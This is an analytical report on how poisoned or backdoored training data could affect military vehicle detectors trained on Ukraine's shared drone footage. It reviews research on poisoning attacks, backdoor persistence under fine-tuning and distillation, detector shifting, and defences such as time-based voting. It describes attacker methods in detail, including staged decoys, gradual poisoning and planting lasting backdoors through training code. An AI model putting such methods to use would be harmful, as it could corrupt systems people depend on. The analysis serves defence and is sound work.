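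The ministry's platform, by contrast, offers the Avengers dataset of 5 million labelled frames, which is about 56 hours of video at 25 frames per second. At the same rate, the other collection's two million hours of video contain roughly 180 billion frames, most of them presumably unlabelled. Anyone who confuses the two collections will think the shared training data is far larger than it is, and that a single bad batch matters far less than it does.

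### Enabled Intelligence's library

In June 2026, Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company that prepares data for the US military, added more than 500,000 hours of combat drone footage from Ukraine to its library, according to UNITED24 Media's *500,000 Hours of Ukraine Combat Footage Are Now Training the Next Generation*. The footage comes with labels, which the company apparently produced itself. Approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries can train their own models on it.

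Public reporting does not name the units or organisations that supplied the footage. It may overlap with OCHI's archive or with Avengers. If the same clip is in two collections, one cannot be used to independently check the other on that clip.

The labelling method is also unclear. Half a million hours of video contain about 45 billion frames, far too many to label by hand, so Enabled Intelligence must have labelled a sample or used software for much of the work. UNITED24 Media reports that the collection is meant to shorten training "by eliminating manual validation". But manual validation lets customers catch errors such as a decoy labelled as a tank, and a customer who skips it depends entirely on whatever checks the company made. Enabled Intelligence also has a $708 million contract to train computer vision algorithms for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery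 for the US government, so a weakness in its labelling procedures could affect more than Ukrainian footage.

### Britain and Avengers Labs

Companies train models on the Avengers dataset through the Avengers Labs platform, which the ministry opened to Ukrainian companies in August 2026. Britain and Ukraine signed an AI partnership on 24 August, and on 25 September the ministry announced that up to 12 British companies would be able to train and test models on the platform. RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform* reports that more than 30 Ukrainian companies use it and that three products from the platform are in service at the front. YAC News' *British defence firms get access to Ukraine's Avengers Labs* (2026) notes that these figures come only from the ministry.

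Britain's Ministry of Defence will choose the companies through a competition. It wants systems that keep working when communications are poor or satellite navigation fails, including autonomous target recognition and drone swarms that a few operators can direct. As with the ZIR module, an operator who loses the link could not correct a model's mistake. The winners will get access once Ukraine completes its export control procedures, which the Ukrainian ministry expected to take a few weeks.

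Ukrainian drones and other sensors supply the data, mostly through DELTA, the ministry's specialists label it, and the British companies train models on it. It is less clear who keeps the trained models. The data must stay on the platform, but the models can evidently leave it, since three products have reached the front. A British company would probably need Ukrainian permission to take its model to Britain, because Resolution No. 310 treats AI models developed under the scheme as military goods, subject to export control.

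A defence source told Janes (2026) that Britain was considering using Ukraine's battlefield data for decision support and target identification. A UK government press release from August, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*, describes a pilot project that uses Ukrainian data and British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors for guarding military bases. The first trial system was about to be installed at a British defence site.

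In March, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence called Ukraine the first country to let others train models for unmanned systems on real battlefield data. In September, officials in London said that Kyiv had never before opened its wartime data to an outside government, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. The British claim is too broad, because the UK government itself announced a deal in June 2025 to share technology datasets from the front with British firms. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, also reports that Ukraine announced a partnership with Germany in April 2026 that covers data from DELTA. Livingstone resolves most of the discrepancy by noting that Ukraine had shared training data with allies before, but Britain is the first foreign country to gain access to the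 platform for training on it. The Ukrainian claim is about which country opened its data first, so it does not conflict with Britain being the first partner on Avengers Labs.

### What the secrecy rules do for the data's integrity

The ministry anonymises the shared data, releases it after a delay, requires companies to train models inside a secure perimeter and bars them from downloading the data. These rules protect secrets and soldiers. A drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", explained in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* that training footage could reveal where units operate, what tactics they use and how they choose targets. The ministry does not present any of the rules as a defence against poisoning, but each of them affects the risk of it.

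The delay gives the ministry time to check a batch before partners train on it. If the ministry trains its own models on fresh data in the meantime, a sudden rise in errors could expose a bad batch while only the ministry has it. A backdoor would probably still go undetected. The ministry has not said how long the delay is or whether anyone uses it to check the data.

A long delay also worsens drift, because Russian crews keep adding cages, improvised armour and camouflage to their vehicles, as CEPA notes. The UK government estimated in 2025 that drone technology evolves every six weeks on average. With a six-week delay, partners would receive pictures of some equipment only after it had changed.

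Anonymisation can hide the origin of a batch of bad data. The ministry has not published what it removes, but if it deletes the unit, place and time from each frame, a company cannot see that several hundred odd-looking frames came from one crew in one week. The ministry could avoid this by replacing these details with codes, so that companies could group frames by source without learning who or where the source was.

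The closed perimeter offers the most protection against tampering. An intruder at a British company would find no copy of the dataset to study, which would make it harder to design clean-label examples that blend in. If the platform also stops companies from changing the shared frames, the intruder could not alter them for everybody else. Because there is one master copy, the ministry can correct a wrong label once instead of asking dozens of companies to fix their own copies.

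But the perimeter also makes outside checks harder. A company that cannot download the frames cannot send a sample to an independent laboratory, or keep a dated copy to check later whether anyone has changed the labels. Training "without direct access" might mean that developers can browse the frames but not export them, or that they submit a model and get it back trained without seeing any frames, in which case they could not check the labels. A company could still test its finished model on its own pictures, if its licence allows the model to leave the perimeter. But a British company is unlikely to have many recent pictures of Russian vehicles, which is why it wants Avengers data.

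### One bad batch in several companies' models

Suppose Russian crews put a new cover on an air defence vehicle so that it looks like a fuel truck from above. They leave it where a Ukrainian drone unit will film it, hoping that future detectors will learn to mistake it for a truck. Labellers mark it as a truck in 400 frames, which enter the shared dataset of 5 million frames. Four companies then train detectors on the parts of the dataset they each need.

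| Company's product | Frames it trains on | Frames from the bad batch | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General vehicle detector | 5,000,000 | 400 | 0.008% |
| Strike drone that homes in on vehicles | 40,000 | 400 | 1% |
| Night-time detector, thermal images only | 10,000 | 150 | 1.5% |
| Shahed interceptor | 50,000 | 0 | 0% |

The interceptor is unaffected because its maker selected only aerial targets. The other three models are likely to classify the covered vehicle as a truck, whatever their poison rate, because the dataset contains no correctly labelled picture of it.

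An army may buy detectors from different companies so that one can catch the other's mistakes. Here the general detector and the strike drone would both give the same wrong result. Staff who did not know that the two companies had used the same frames might take this agreement as confirmation.

The ministry might find the error after three weeks and correct the labels, but this would help only models trained afterwards. A company that retrains every week would soon have a corrected model, while a company that retrains twice a year might leave the old model on its drones for months.

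Pooling also dilutes bad data. If the drone unit had trained a detector on 4,000 frames of its own, the 400 bad ones would have made up 10 percent of the data, instead of 0.008 percent of the pooled data. Other crews may also film the same vehicle from the side or while it is firing a missile, which would contradict the label. According to Euromaidan Press, more than 9,000 Ukrainian drones are in the air collecting footage, so there is a good chance of a second view in busy sectors.

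How much this helps depends on where the error came from. A dishonest crew's labels or videos would stand out against everyone else's. A convincing disguise is harder to catch because it can fool every crew that flies over it, and their footage will then agree. More crews don't help if one labelling team makes the same mistake on all their frames, or if an intruder changes data in the central store.

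The uneven quality of battlefield data also makes false labels somewhat harder to spot. More than a dozen developers, drone makers and military insiders told Euromaidan Press that quality is often very inconsistent, and that footage is often scattered across units and databases. A checker who sees careless labels every day has less reason to suspect that another wrong label is deliberate. The scattered databases make developers' work harder, but they may hold original recordings that someone could use to check a doubtful frame.

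The published plans give British companies access to Ukrainian data but describe no British footage going into Avengers. If twelve more companies joined, a bad batch could therefore spread to up to twelve more places, with no new data to dilute it. The companies could also help find errors. A team in Bristol, for example, might notice that its model keeps confusing two vehicles and trace the problem to the labels, provided it can see the frames and knows whom to tell.

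### Warning partners and recalling bad data

To deal with the false truck labels, the ministry would have to identify the affected frames, tell every company that had trained on them and make sure each company replaced its model. The published rules do not provide for this. According to Asters's summary of Resolution No. 310, an access agreement must cover confidentiality, monitoring of access conditions, liability for breaches and the use of subcontractors, among other things. The summary lists no duty for the ministry to warn companies about bad data, no duty for companies to report suspicious frames and no procedure for withdrawing a model. Its list is not exhaustive, so individual agreements may include such terms.

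Ukraine's Ministry of Defence checks whether an applicant has Russian owners or managers, is under sanctions or operates in occupied territory. These entry checks should keep hostile companies away from the data, but they do not test whether the data is sound.

The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, which the two leaders signed in August, comes closer to covering warnings and recalls. It mentions neither, but it promises "joint assurance" and "trusted safeguards on data", and either phrase could include them. The declaration is not legally binding and leaves further arrangements to the following months. It also allows the two countries to extend the partnership's results to trusted allies. A third country that received a British model trained in Avengers Labs might have no agreement with the Ukrainian ministry, and would depend on Britain to pass on a warning.

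Sublicences could lengthen the chain in the same way. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), Ukraine's general rules for licensing the defence ministry's intellectual property, in force since July 2026, let licence holders grant sublicences if their agreement permits it. It is unclear whether these rules apply to models from Avengers Labs.

Because companies train inside the closed platform, the ministry could record which frames went into which model and, in a recall, look up every model trained on the 400 bad ones. It has not said whether it keeps such records. Enabled Intelligence could do the same only if its customers also train on its systems. If they download the footage instead, it could tell them which clips to delete but would have to rely on them to retrain their models.

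## What theory says about retraining speed and exposure

A recall works only if somebody finds the bad frames. Otherwise they stay in use until they are too old for the training window, so the retraining schedule determines how strongly they affect each model and for how long. Simple arithmetic shows much of this effect, and published theory describes limits on what an attacker can achieve.

### How poison enters and leaves the training window

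Suppose a team trains a new model every week from a clean base model. It uses all the data from the last W weeks and collects about the same amount each week. An attacker supplies a share a of the new data for d weeks and then stops. The poison rate peaks at

a × min(d, W) / W

where min(d, W) is the smaller of the two numbers. If a is 2 percent and d is three weeks, the rate peaks at 0.5 percent with a 12-week window and at 1.5 percent with a 4-week window. With 2,000 new frames a week, the attacker contributes 120 frames in both cases. The longer window spreads them among 24,000 frames and the shorter one among 8,000.

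Poisoned data also leaves the shorter window sooner. Each poisoned batch stays in the training data for W weeks, so W + d − 1 weekly models are trained on some poisoned data. That makes 6 models with the 4-week window and 14 with the 12-week window.

The poison rates of all the affected models add up to 6 percentage points, or a × d, with either window. The 4-week window concentrates the poison in fewer models, while the 12-week window spreads it more thinly over more of them. Which is worse depends on the poison rate the attack needs. An attack that needs 1 percent produces four bad models with the 4-week window and none with the 12-week window. One that needs only 0.3 percent produces six with the 4-week window and twelve with the 12-week window. Attacks differ widely in the rate they need, so neither window is safer against every attack.

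A longer window does not dilute the poison if the attacker never stops, because once d is at least W, the poison rate equals a regardless of W. A longer window also does not help with netted carriers while the netting is new, because the older footage shows no netting.

### Why fine-tuning and automatic labels can stop the clearing

The formula assumes that dropping a frame from the data also removes its effect on the model. This is true when the team trains afresh from a clean base. But fine-tuning starts from last week's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which still reflect every earlier batch. Frames can therefore affect the model long after they leave the 4-week window, and the team may not realize this.

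Models do forget, so later training on clean data might still remove a backdoor. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) worked out when this happens in a simplified setting, where a network's outputs change in proportion to changes in its parameters. Further training affects the output for a picture only if it moves the parameters in a direction that matters for that picture. Training on clean footage without yellow discs may hardly move the parameters that make the detector ignore carriers with a disc, so the detector could improve on everything else and keep its backdoor.

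In this theory, completely removing the backdoor requires training that directly counteracts it without affecting normal performance. For the hypothetical detector, suitable examples would be pictures of carriers with the disc, correctly labelled as carriers. The enemy can withhold such pictures by keeping the discs off its vehicles until it needs them.

Real networks follow the simplified theory only approximately. Zhu and colleagues note that the backdoor and the normal task often overlap, in which case ordinary fine-tuning could weaken the backdoor. Their result therefore shows that a backdoor can survive fine-tuning, but not how often it will. They also found that a few poisoned examples could revive backdoors that existing repair methods appeared to have removed, so a returning attacker might need less poison than the first time.

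Letting the old model label new data causes a different problem, because it creates poisoned examples with recent dates. In *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026), student models acquired a backdoor from the model that supervised their training, even though their own data contained no malicious answers. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) reports the same for backdoors activated by a pattern in an image. Neither paper tested vehicle detectors, but a detector that suggests labels for the next training set could pass on its mistakes similarly.

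Suppose the attacker stops after three weeks, but 2 percent of new frames still show the pattern. The old detector gets all of them wrong, and labellers correct half. Each new batch is then 1 percent poison, so the poison rate settles at 1 percent instead of falling to zero, and it stays there as long as each new model repeats the mistake.

### Three meanings of speed

A force that says it retrains faster may have shortened the time between releases, the training window, or the delay between collecting data and using it. The US Navy, for example, cut the time it takes to deploy a model from six months to less than a week, but that figure does not show how far back the training data goes.

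Frequent releases give an attacker more attempts. Over 36 weeks, a team that releases every six weeks puts out 6 models, and a team that releases weekly puts out 36. If each release has an independent 5 percent chance of being poisoned, the chance of at least one bad model is 26 percent for the slower team and 84 percent for the faster one. But a bad model stays in service for six weeks on the slower team and only one week on the faster one, so both teams spend an average of 1.8 of the 36 weeks with a bad model.

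This equality holds only if the next model is clean. With a 12-week window and weekly releases, consecutive models share 11 of their 12 weeks of data. Replacing a bad model then achieves little until somebody removes the bad frames or they fall outside the window.

The chance of success may also rise as the attacker learns from earlier releases. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who watches every update and chooses the next poisoned example accordingly. It cites earlier work in which such attackers did significantly more damage than those who had to prepare all their poison in advance. It also derives upper limits on the long-run average damage, but these can be computed only for estimating an average and for linear classifiers, which are far simpler than a vehicle detector. The theory also assumes that the attacker knows everything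 about the model. A Russian crew would mostly learn whether drones still find its carriers, which is a slow and noisy signal, though each release gives it another chance to observe the result.

Delaying the use of collected data does not by itself reduce the number of bad models. With a two-week delay, poison enters the models two weeks later and also leaves them two weeks later. The delay helps only if someone uses it to check the data or to wait for other crews' footage of the same vehicle. It can also keep a bad model in use longer. A team can delete known bad frames at once, but if it needs newly filmed and correctly labelled carriers to repair the model, it has to wait out the delay before using that footage.

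| Change | Poison rate | Life of a bad model | Attacker's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| More frequent releases, same window | No change | Shorter once the bad data is gone | More |
| Shorter window | Higher after a brief attack, no change under a constant one | Shorter if the team trains afresh | No change |
| Shorter delay | No change, unless the team drops checks to achieve it | Shorter if the repair needs new footage | Same number, with faster feedback |

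### How far an attacker can shift a detector

A longer memory makes a model harder to poison, and the size of this effect is known exactly for one simple kind of detector. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed software that detects unusual inputs, such as malicious requests to a web server. The detector averages its training data to find a centre, raises an alarm for any input farther away than a fixed radius, and updates the centre as new data arrives.

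The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular malicious input as normal. They cannot change existing data, but they can add their own, and they know the detector's current state. Their best strategy is to add points just inside the detector's boundary, on the side nearest the malicious input. Each point pulls the centre slightly in that direction, and the boundary moves with it.

If the attacker supplies all the new data, how far the detector moves depends on whether it discards old examples. A detector that starts with n examples and never discards any moves by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii after i attack points. A detector that always keeps n examples, discarding one for each new arrival, moves by i/n radii. For n = 1,000, the attacker needs the following numbers of points.

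| Shift of the centre | Unlimited memory | Fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |

If a detector keeps every training example, an attacker needs a very large amount of data to shift it far, but the detector also can't adapt to legitimate change. Kloft and Laskov studied several rules for choosing which example to discard and found that an attacker could defeat all of them with a feasible amount of data. In their tests on real web traffic, an attacker with full control needed to replace at most 35 percent of the training examples.

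The defender fares much better when the attacker controls only a share a of the new data. The expected shift then never exceeds a / (1 − a) radii, however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5 percent of the data can move the centre by 0.053 radii, and one with 20 percent by 0.25 radii. The window length affects only how quickly the attacker approaches this limit. With 5 percent of the data, the attacker gets halfway there after about three weeks if the window holds four weeks of data, and after about nine weeks if it holds twelve.

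The limit assumes that the detector keeps learning from all honest data. In practice it may reject honest examples that fall outside the shifted boundary, which raises the attacker's share of what remains. Kloft and Laskov therefore have the system return to a safe earlier state and stop updating if too many honest inputs set off alarms. With a false-alarm limit of 0.5 percent, the 5 percent attacker's maximum shift rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii. To collect enough data to measure the false-alarm rate, they suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, before training on it.

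Their experiments support the theory. For 20 types of web attack, they calculated that the attacker would need between 5.5 and 15.2 percent of the traffic. They then simulated one attack with a predicted threshold of 15.2 percent, which failed at 14 percent and succeeded at 16 percent.

However, the proof assumes that honest data always has the same average. At the front that average shifts, which is why armies retrain. When Russian crews cover their vehicles in new netting, honest footage could trigger the cut-off and stop the updates when the team needs them.

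A similar limit applies to classifiers in general. In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026), an attacker who supplies a share *a* of the training data can force an error of about *a* / (1 − *a*) on any method that always gives the same answer for the same input. For *a* = 2 percent, the error is also about 2 percent, but the attacker can concentrate all of it on one kind of vehicle. If a week's 1,960 honest frames include 40 netted carriers, the attacker can add 40 frames showing the same carriers labelled as trucks. No learning method can tell from these frames alone which label is right, and a detector that settles on "truck" will miss every netted carrier.

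Blanc proves that randomised answers can halve the worst-case error. In the example, the detector would answer "carrier" half the time, which amounts to reporting a 50 percent probability. This is of little use to a drone that has lost its link, but an operator who sees the probability knows the detector is unsure. With the same 2 percent share, an intruder who rewrites existing examples in the data store could force an error of about 4 percent on a method without randomisation.

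### Voting among models from different weeks

All these limits depend on the attacker's share of the data, which a team may not know and which an attacker can easily increase by posting clips online. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) measures attacks by time instead. An attack's earliness is the time from its first poisoned example to the end of data collection, and its duration is the time from its first poisoned example to its last. If a crew began staging decoys four weeks before collection ended and stopped after a week, the earliness is four weeks and the duration is one week.

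One defence is to train a separate model for each period and let the most recent models vote. Poison from the last four weeks cannot affect a model trained before then, no matter how many frames the attacker supplied. For each picture, the team can count the votes and calculate how early an attack must have begun to change the result.

Suppose nine models, each trained on a different week's data, all vote to label a vehicle a carrier. An attack that began up to four weeks earlier can change at most four votes, so "carrier" still wins five to four. An attack that began five weeks earlier could change five votes and win. The guarantee is weaker when the models disagree. If the two oldest models had voted "truck", the guarantee would cover only attacks that began up to two weeks earlier.

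The same vote delays the recognition of a real new vehicle. Suppose the enemy introduces a carrier that all the older models mistake for a truck. After one week, one of the nine models has learned the correct label. After four weeks, four have, and the other five still outvote them. The correct label wins only in week five, though it could win sooner if the older models disagreed about what the vehicle is. The vote cannot distinguish poisoned data from a real change, because in both cases the recent models disagree with the older ones.

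Faster retraining shortens the period of poisoning that a given number of models can withstand. Nine daily models, each trained on a single day's footage, withstand an attack that began up to four days earlier, and they accept a new vehicle on day five. Withstanding four weeks of poisoning would require 57 daily models, which would be difficult to run on a drone's small chip. Wang and Feizi suggest saving computing power by letting the models share most of their layers, but this is safe only if nobody has poisoned the shared layers.

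The models must also be independent. If the team fine-tunes each week's model from the previous one, poison from one week can reach every later vote. Overlapping training windows have a milder effect. If each of the nine models trains on three weeks of data, a single poisoned week affects three models, and the vote withstands attacks lasting two weeks instead of four.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 headlines from the news site HuffPost, dated 2012 to 2017. They trained a new model every month to sort headlines into 41 categories. A single model trained on the latest month was right 54 percent of the time, and a vote among 24 monthly models was nearly as accurate. For a sizable share of the headlines, the vote's answer was provably safe against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. These mathematical guarantees apply to the headlines in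 the test, and the experiment did not involve real attackers.

Bose and colleagues point out that this theory covers only an attacker who poisons a finished dataset once and does not react to new models. The vote count should still hold against an attacker who adapts, because four weeks of poison reach only four of the nine models, whatever poison the attacker chooses. But it offers no guarantee against an enemy that has staged decoys throughout the war, because that attack began before the team trained the oldest voting model and has never stopped.

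### What protection costs when the world changes

Long windows and votes among older models both rely on old data, and the effect on accuracy depends on what the model has to recognise. In the headline test, extending the training data from one month to twelve reduced accuracy on world news from 59 to 26 percent, because the news kept changing. Accuracy on travel headlines rose from 52 to 62 percent, because the extra examples helped more than their age hurt. Overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, so the overall figure showed neither change. Similarly, old pictures might help a vehicle detector recognise a truck that hasn't changed but make it worse at recognising a carrier that now has a cage on its roof.

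*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) formalizes the trade-off between training on too few examples and training on outdated ones. A model trained on the r most recent examples has a statistical error proportional to √(ν/r), where ν measures the model's complexity, and a drift error proportional to r × Δ, where Δ is the most the data distribution can change from one example to the next. The best r is proportional to (ν/Δ²)^(1/3), and the resulting error is proportional to (νΔ)^(1/3). If Δ becomes eight times as large, the best r falls to a quarter of its previous value, and the error at that r doubles.

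The theory does not include an attacker, but one is easy to add. If m of the r examples are poisoned, they add at most about m/r to the error. Suppose, for illustration, that a window of W weeks gives a statistical error of 16/√W percentage points and a drift error of W points. Without poison, the best window is four weeks, with a total error of 12 points. An attacker who supplies 2 percent of the data for three weeks adds up to 6/W points, and the best window becomes five weeks. If the attacker supplies 20 percent, the best window becomes nine weeks. An attacker who never stops adds the same amount at every window length, so the best window remains four weeks.

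In this example, a small, brief attack hardly justifies keeping much older data. But the calculation uses the average error over all inputs. A team that fears a backdoor affecting one type of vehicle may reasonably accept a higher average error to lower the poison rate.

A team usually does not know how fast the front is changing, and the algorithm of Mazzetto and Upfal works without that information. It starts with the newest data and keeps doubling the window until the longer stretch looks clearly different from the shorter one. The resulting error is within a constant factor of what the best window would guarantee. An attacker could exploit this rule by making recent footage look unusual, so that the algorithm stops at a short window, where the attacker's frames make up a larger share.

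Delay can itself reduce accuracy. Botos, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, trained image classifiers on a stream of pictures with delayed labels. On a large set of photographs to be matched to places, accuracy fell from 20.2 percent without delay to 11.7 percent with a delay of 100 steps. About half of this loss came from the first 10 steps. Satellite images changed more slowly, and the first 10 steps of delay lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. A step is a batch of pictures, so the results cannot be converted into days at the front. They do suggest that even a short delay for checking can substantially reduce accuracy when the scene changes quickly.

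With the same computing budget, letting a model label the newest pictures generally did no better than waiting for the real labels. Botos and colleagues did better by training on older, correctly labelled pictures that resembled the newest ones. This recovered all the accuracy lost to a 10-step delay on photographs of landmarks, but almost none on school yearbook portraits, where people's appearance changed over the decades. An army could use the method for a familiar vehicle in a new landscape, but its archive would contain few useful pictures for recognising a vehicle that nobody has filmed before.

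### Where the models stop fitting a front

The theories mostly assume that training examples are independent, but frames from one drone flight are not, because hundreds of them may show the same vehicle from almost the same angle. A batch of 2,000 frames might contain only a few dozen separate scenes, which is less variety than the formulas assume. One staged scene can therefore influence training much more than its amount of data would indicate.

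The amount of honest footage also changes from week to week, and an enemy that watches the weather can attack when there is little of it. In the window model, the attacker supplies 40 of 2,000 weekly frames, or 2 percent. If fog keeps most drones on the ground and honest footage falls from 1,960 frames to 360, the same 40 frames make up 10 percent of the batch.

For some targets, such as Shahed drones, the enemy controls close to 100 percent of the recorded scenes. Formulas such as a / (1 − a) give no useful guarantee here, because the limit is already 9 radii at a share of 90 percent and keeps growing. The recordings are still useful if they show the real weapon and people label them correctly, so not every scene the enemy controls produces a misleading example. But a team cannot calculate the share of misleading examples from the share of scenes the enemy controls.

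Voting across periods needs reliable dates. Wang and Feizi assume that the attacker cannot set them, but an attacker can set the recording time stored in a video file. The date on which a military server first received the file is harder to fake and works just as well for the vote. Partners who train on Ukraine's anonymised data could use the method only if the ministry leaves some form of date on each frame.

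In other respects the theories overstate the risk. Kloft and Laskov, like Bose and colleagues, assume an attacker who knows the model and can choose the most damaging example each time. A vehicle crew with paint and netting has much less control, so real attacks from the ground should usually do much less damage than the theoretical maximum.

None of these works covers an enemy that causes the drift as well as poisoning the data. Such an enemy could first change the appearance of many vehicles at once, making Ukraine's older footage much less useful. If the team responded by cutting its training window from 12 weeks to 4, a three-week attack that would have poisoned 0.5 percent of the training data would poison 1.5 percent.

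## What experiments show about poisoning models that keep learning

Researchers have poisoned many kinds of model just once and measured the damage, but few have followed a model through several rounds of retraining. The best-known attempt concerns models of internet traffic, which operators retrain, as armies do theirs, because normal behaviour keeps changing.

### A traffic detector retrained every week

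In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) attacked software that detects sudden floods of traffic on a backbone network. The detector learns the few patterns that account for most of the variation in one week's traffic. The following week, it raises an alarm when traffic departs too far from those patterns. Operators then retrain it from scratch on the latest week, leaving out anything that set off an alarm.

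To flood one route later without being noticed, the attacker first sends extra traffic along it, mostly when it is already busy. This makes traffic on the route vary more, which trains the detector to treat large variation there as normal.

The first test used recorded traffic from Abilene, an American research network with 12 nodes. After training on clean data, the detector missed 3.67 percent of simulated floods. An attacker who could see the traffic on only one link raised this to 28 percent by adding an average of 10 percent to the traffic on the affected links. An attacker with full knowledge, including of future traffic, raised it to 38 percent with the same amount. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, an earlier summary by the same group (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), reports a 24 percent miss rate for a similar one-link attack and finds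 that letting the detector learn more patterns did not help.

In the second test the attacker began by adding a little traffic and added more each week. When traffic on the affected links grew by 5 percent a week, the detector missed half of all floods after three weeks. At 15 percent a week, it missed more than 70 percent. The alarm filter gave little protection. It removed only about 5 percent of the attacker's traffic under the slower schedules. Under the fastest schedule it removed much more at first, but after a month enough had got through to mistrain the detector, and the filter then let through as much as it did under the slower ones.

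Traffic growth of 5 percent a week compounds to about 16 percent over three weeks. An attacker working within a single week had to add roughly 18 percent to make the detector miss half the floods, so the gradual attack ended up needing almost as much extra traffic. Its advantage was that no week looked very different from the one before.

According to the arithmetic in the previous section, retraining from scratch on a single week of data should clear out old poison quickly. It did not help here because the attacker kept adding poison and each model selected the next one's training data. A military team that uses its current detector to select the footage people see would have the same weakness.

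However, the second test used artificial traffic. The researchers had six months of real recordings, but the traffic in them changed so much that the detector worked inconsistently from week to week even without an attacker. They argue that steady traffic is the easy case for a detector, so a failure there is strong evidence of a weakness. That is fair, but the test doesn't show how slow poisoning works when legitimate data is also changing, as it is at the front. Drift might hide the attacker's small changes or overwhelm them.

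Later work on industrial plants has had mixed results. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) found neural detectors more robust to this kind of gradual attack. It added each round of new data to the existing training set instead of replacing it, which may explain part of the difference, since keeping old data makes a model harder to shift. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) assumes that the attacker knows when retraining happens. An attacker who does not know has to insert the poison several times. A Russian crew would not know a Ukrainian team's cut-off date for new data, but if the team retrains every few days, the crew hardly needs to know it, because anything a drone films today could be in a training set by next week.

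### One bad batch in a sequence

Continual learning means training one model on a series of batches without starting over. It resembles repeated fine-tuning, and a bad batch can do more harm in continual learning than in ordinary training. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, split into five batches of two classes each.

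The attacker supplied only the third batch, with correct labels, and could see neither the model nor the other batches. In the more harmful version, the attacker degraded every picture of one class, for example by blurring it, and left the other class unchanged. The model could then tell the two classes apart by the blur instead of learning what the objects looked like.

| Training method | Accuracy on earlier classes | On the poisoned batch's classes | On later classes |
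|---|---|---|---|
| All batches together, clean | 93.4% | 93.6% | 92.4% |
| All batches together, poisoned | 93.8% | 46.2% | 92.7% |
| One batch after another, clean | 62.3% | 50.2% | 63.9% |
| One batch after another, poisoned | 43.8% | 41.9% | 50.2% |

When the model trained on everything at once, the damage stayed within the poisoned batch, but when it trained in sequence, the batch also damaged what it had learned before and afterwards. These results come from one method of continual learning. Another method, which reached only 18 percent accuracy without any poison, lost about 3 percentage points when poisoned. Degrading both classes in the same way also did much less harm.

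The attacker needs to poison a large share of a batch. On a larger dataset with 100 classes, the full attack poisoned half of one batch, or 5 percent of all the training data. Reducing this to 4 percent of the data made the attack much weaker. Short retraining cycles produce small batches, where a large share takes fewer poisoned examples, so in wartime retraining the poisoned share of each batch matters as well as the share of the whole archive.

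Testing did not reliably expose the attack. If the team holds out part of the new batch as its test set, the test pictures have the same blur and the score looks reasonable. The same model did much worse on clean pictures. The Ukrainian ministry's separate test set should avoid this problem for familiar vehicles, but the only test pictures of a vehicle that has just appeared may come from the suspect batch.

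Teams can make a model retain more of what it has already learned. Pawlak and colleagues found that strengthening this protection tenfold cut the loss on later batches from 12.6 to 7.4 but raised the loss on earlier ones from 3.1 to 7.1. Mixing stored pictures from earlier batches into each update brought the results closer to those of joint training, at least when the stored pictures were clean.

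Each batch in these experiments introduces new classes. A new batch from the front mostly contains the same kinds of vehicle in new conditions, which should overwrite less of the old knowledge. The experiments therefore probably exaggerate the damage to earlier classes for a vehicle detector, particularly if the team keeps using its archive. However, the attacker in the experiments poisons only once, while an enemy at the front can keep poisoning new batches. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) distinguishes infrequent attacks from frequent ones, in which the number of poisoned batches keeps growing with time.

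### Whether a backdoor survives the next update

Continued training can also help the defender by erasing a backdoor. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) planted three well-known kinds of backdoor in the first of five batches. The model's attention was at first on the attacker's pattern, but after two or three more batches it returned to the animal in the picture, and all three attacks failed.

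The researchers then designed lasting backdoors, which tie the pattern to the parts of the network that change least during later training. Planting one requires either tampering with the training code or controlling the training on one batch. A vehicle crew can do neither, but someone who slips altered code into a popular open-source library might manage the first, and a contractor who trains a model for the army might manage the second.

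Backdoors in object detectors may last longer. *BadDet* (2022), which introduced four backdoor attacks on detectors, found that further training on another task could not entirely remove the backdoor. The two results are compatible if, as the theory in the previous section suggests, later training removes a backdoor only when it changes the parameters the backdoor depends on. Each of Guo's batches introduced new classes and changed the network a great deal. Another week of footage showing the same trucks from the same height would change a vehicle detector less, so a backdoor in it might last longer than three updates.

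### Malware detectors and their human analysts

Malware detection is probably the closest civilian counterpart to a frontline pipeline, because the opponent adapts on purpose, the model goes out of date within months, and analysts can label only a small part of what arrives. The detector in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023) gets labels for 50 apps a month, about 1 percent of the total. Its F1 score is 89 percent, compared with the 99 percent possible when malware does not change. The paper describes protecting such a system against poisoning as an open problem. Its main concern is apps that analysts label correctly but that still shift the boundary between malicious and harmless.

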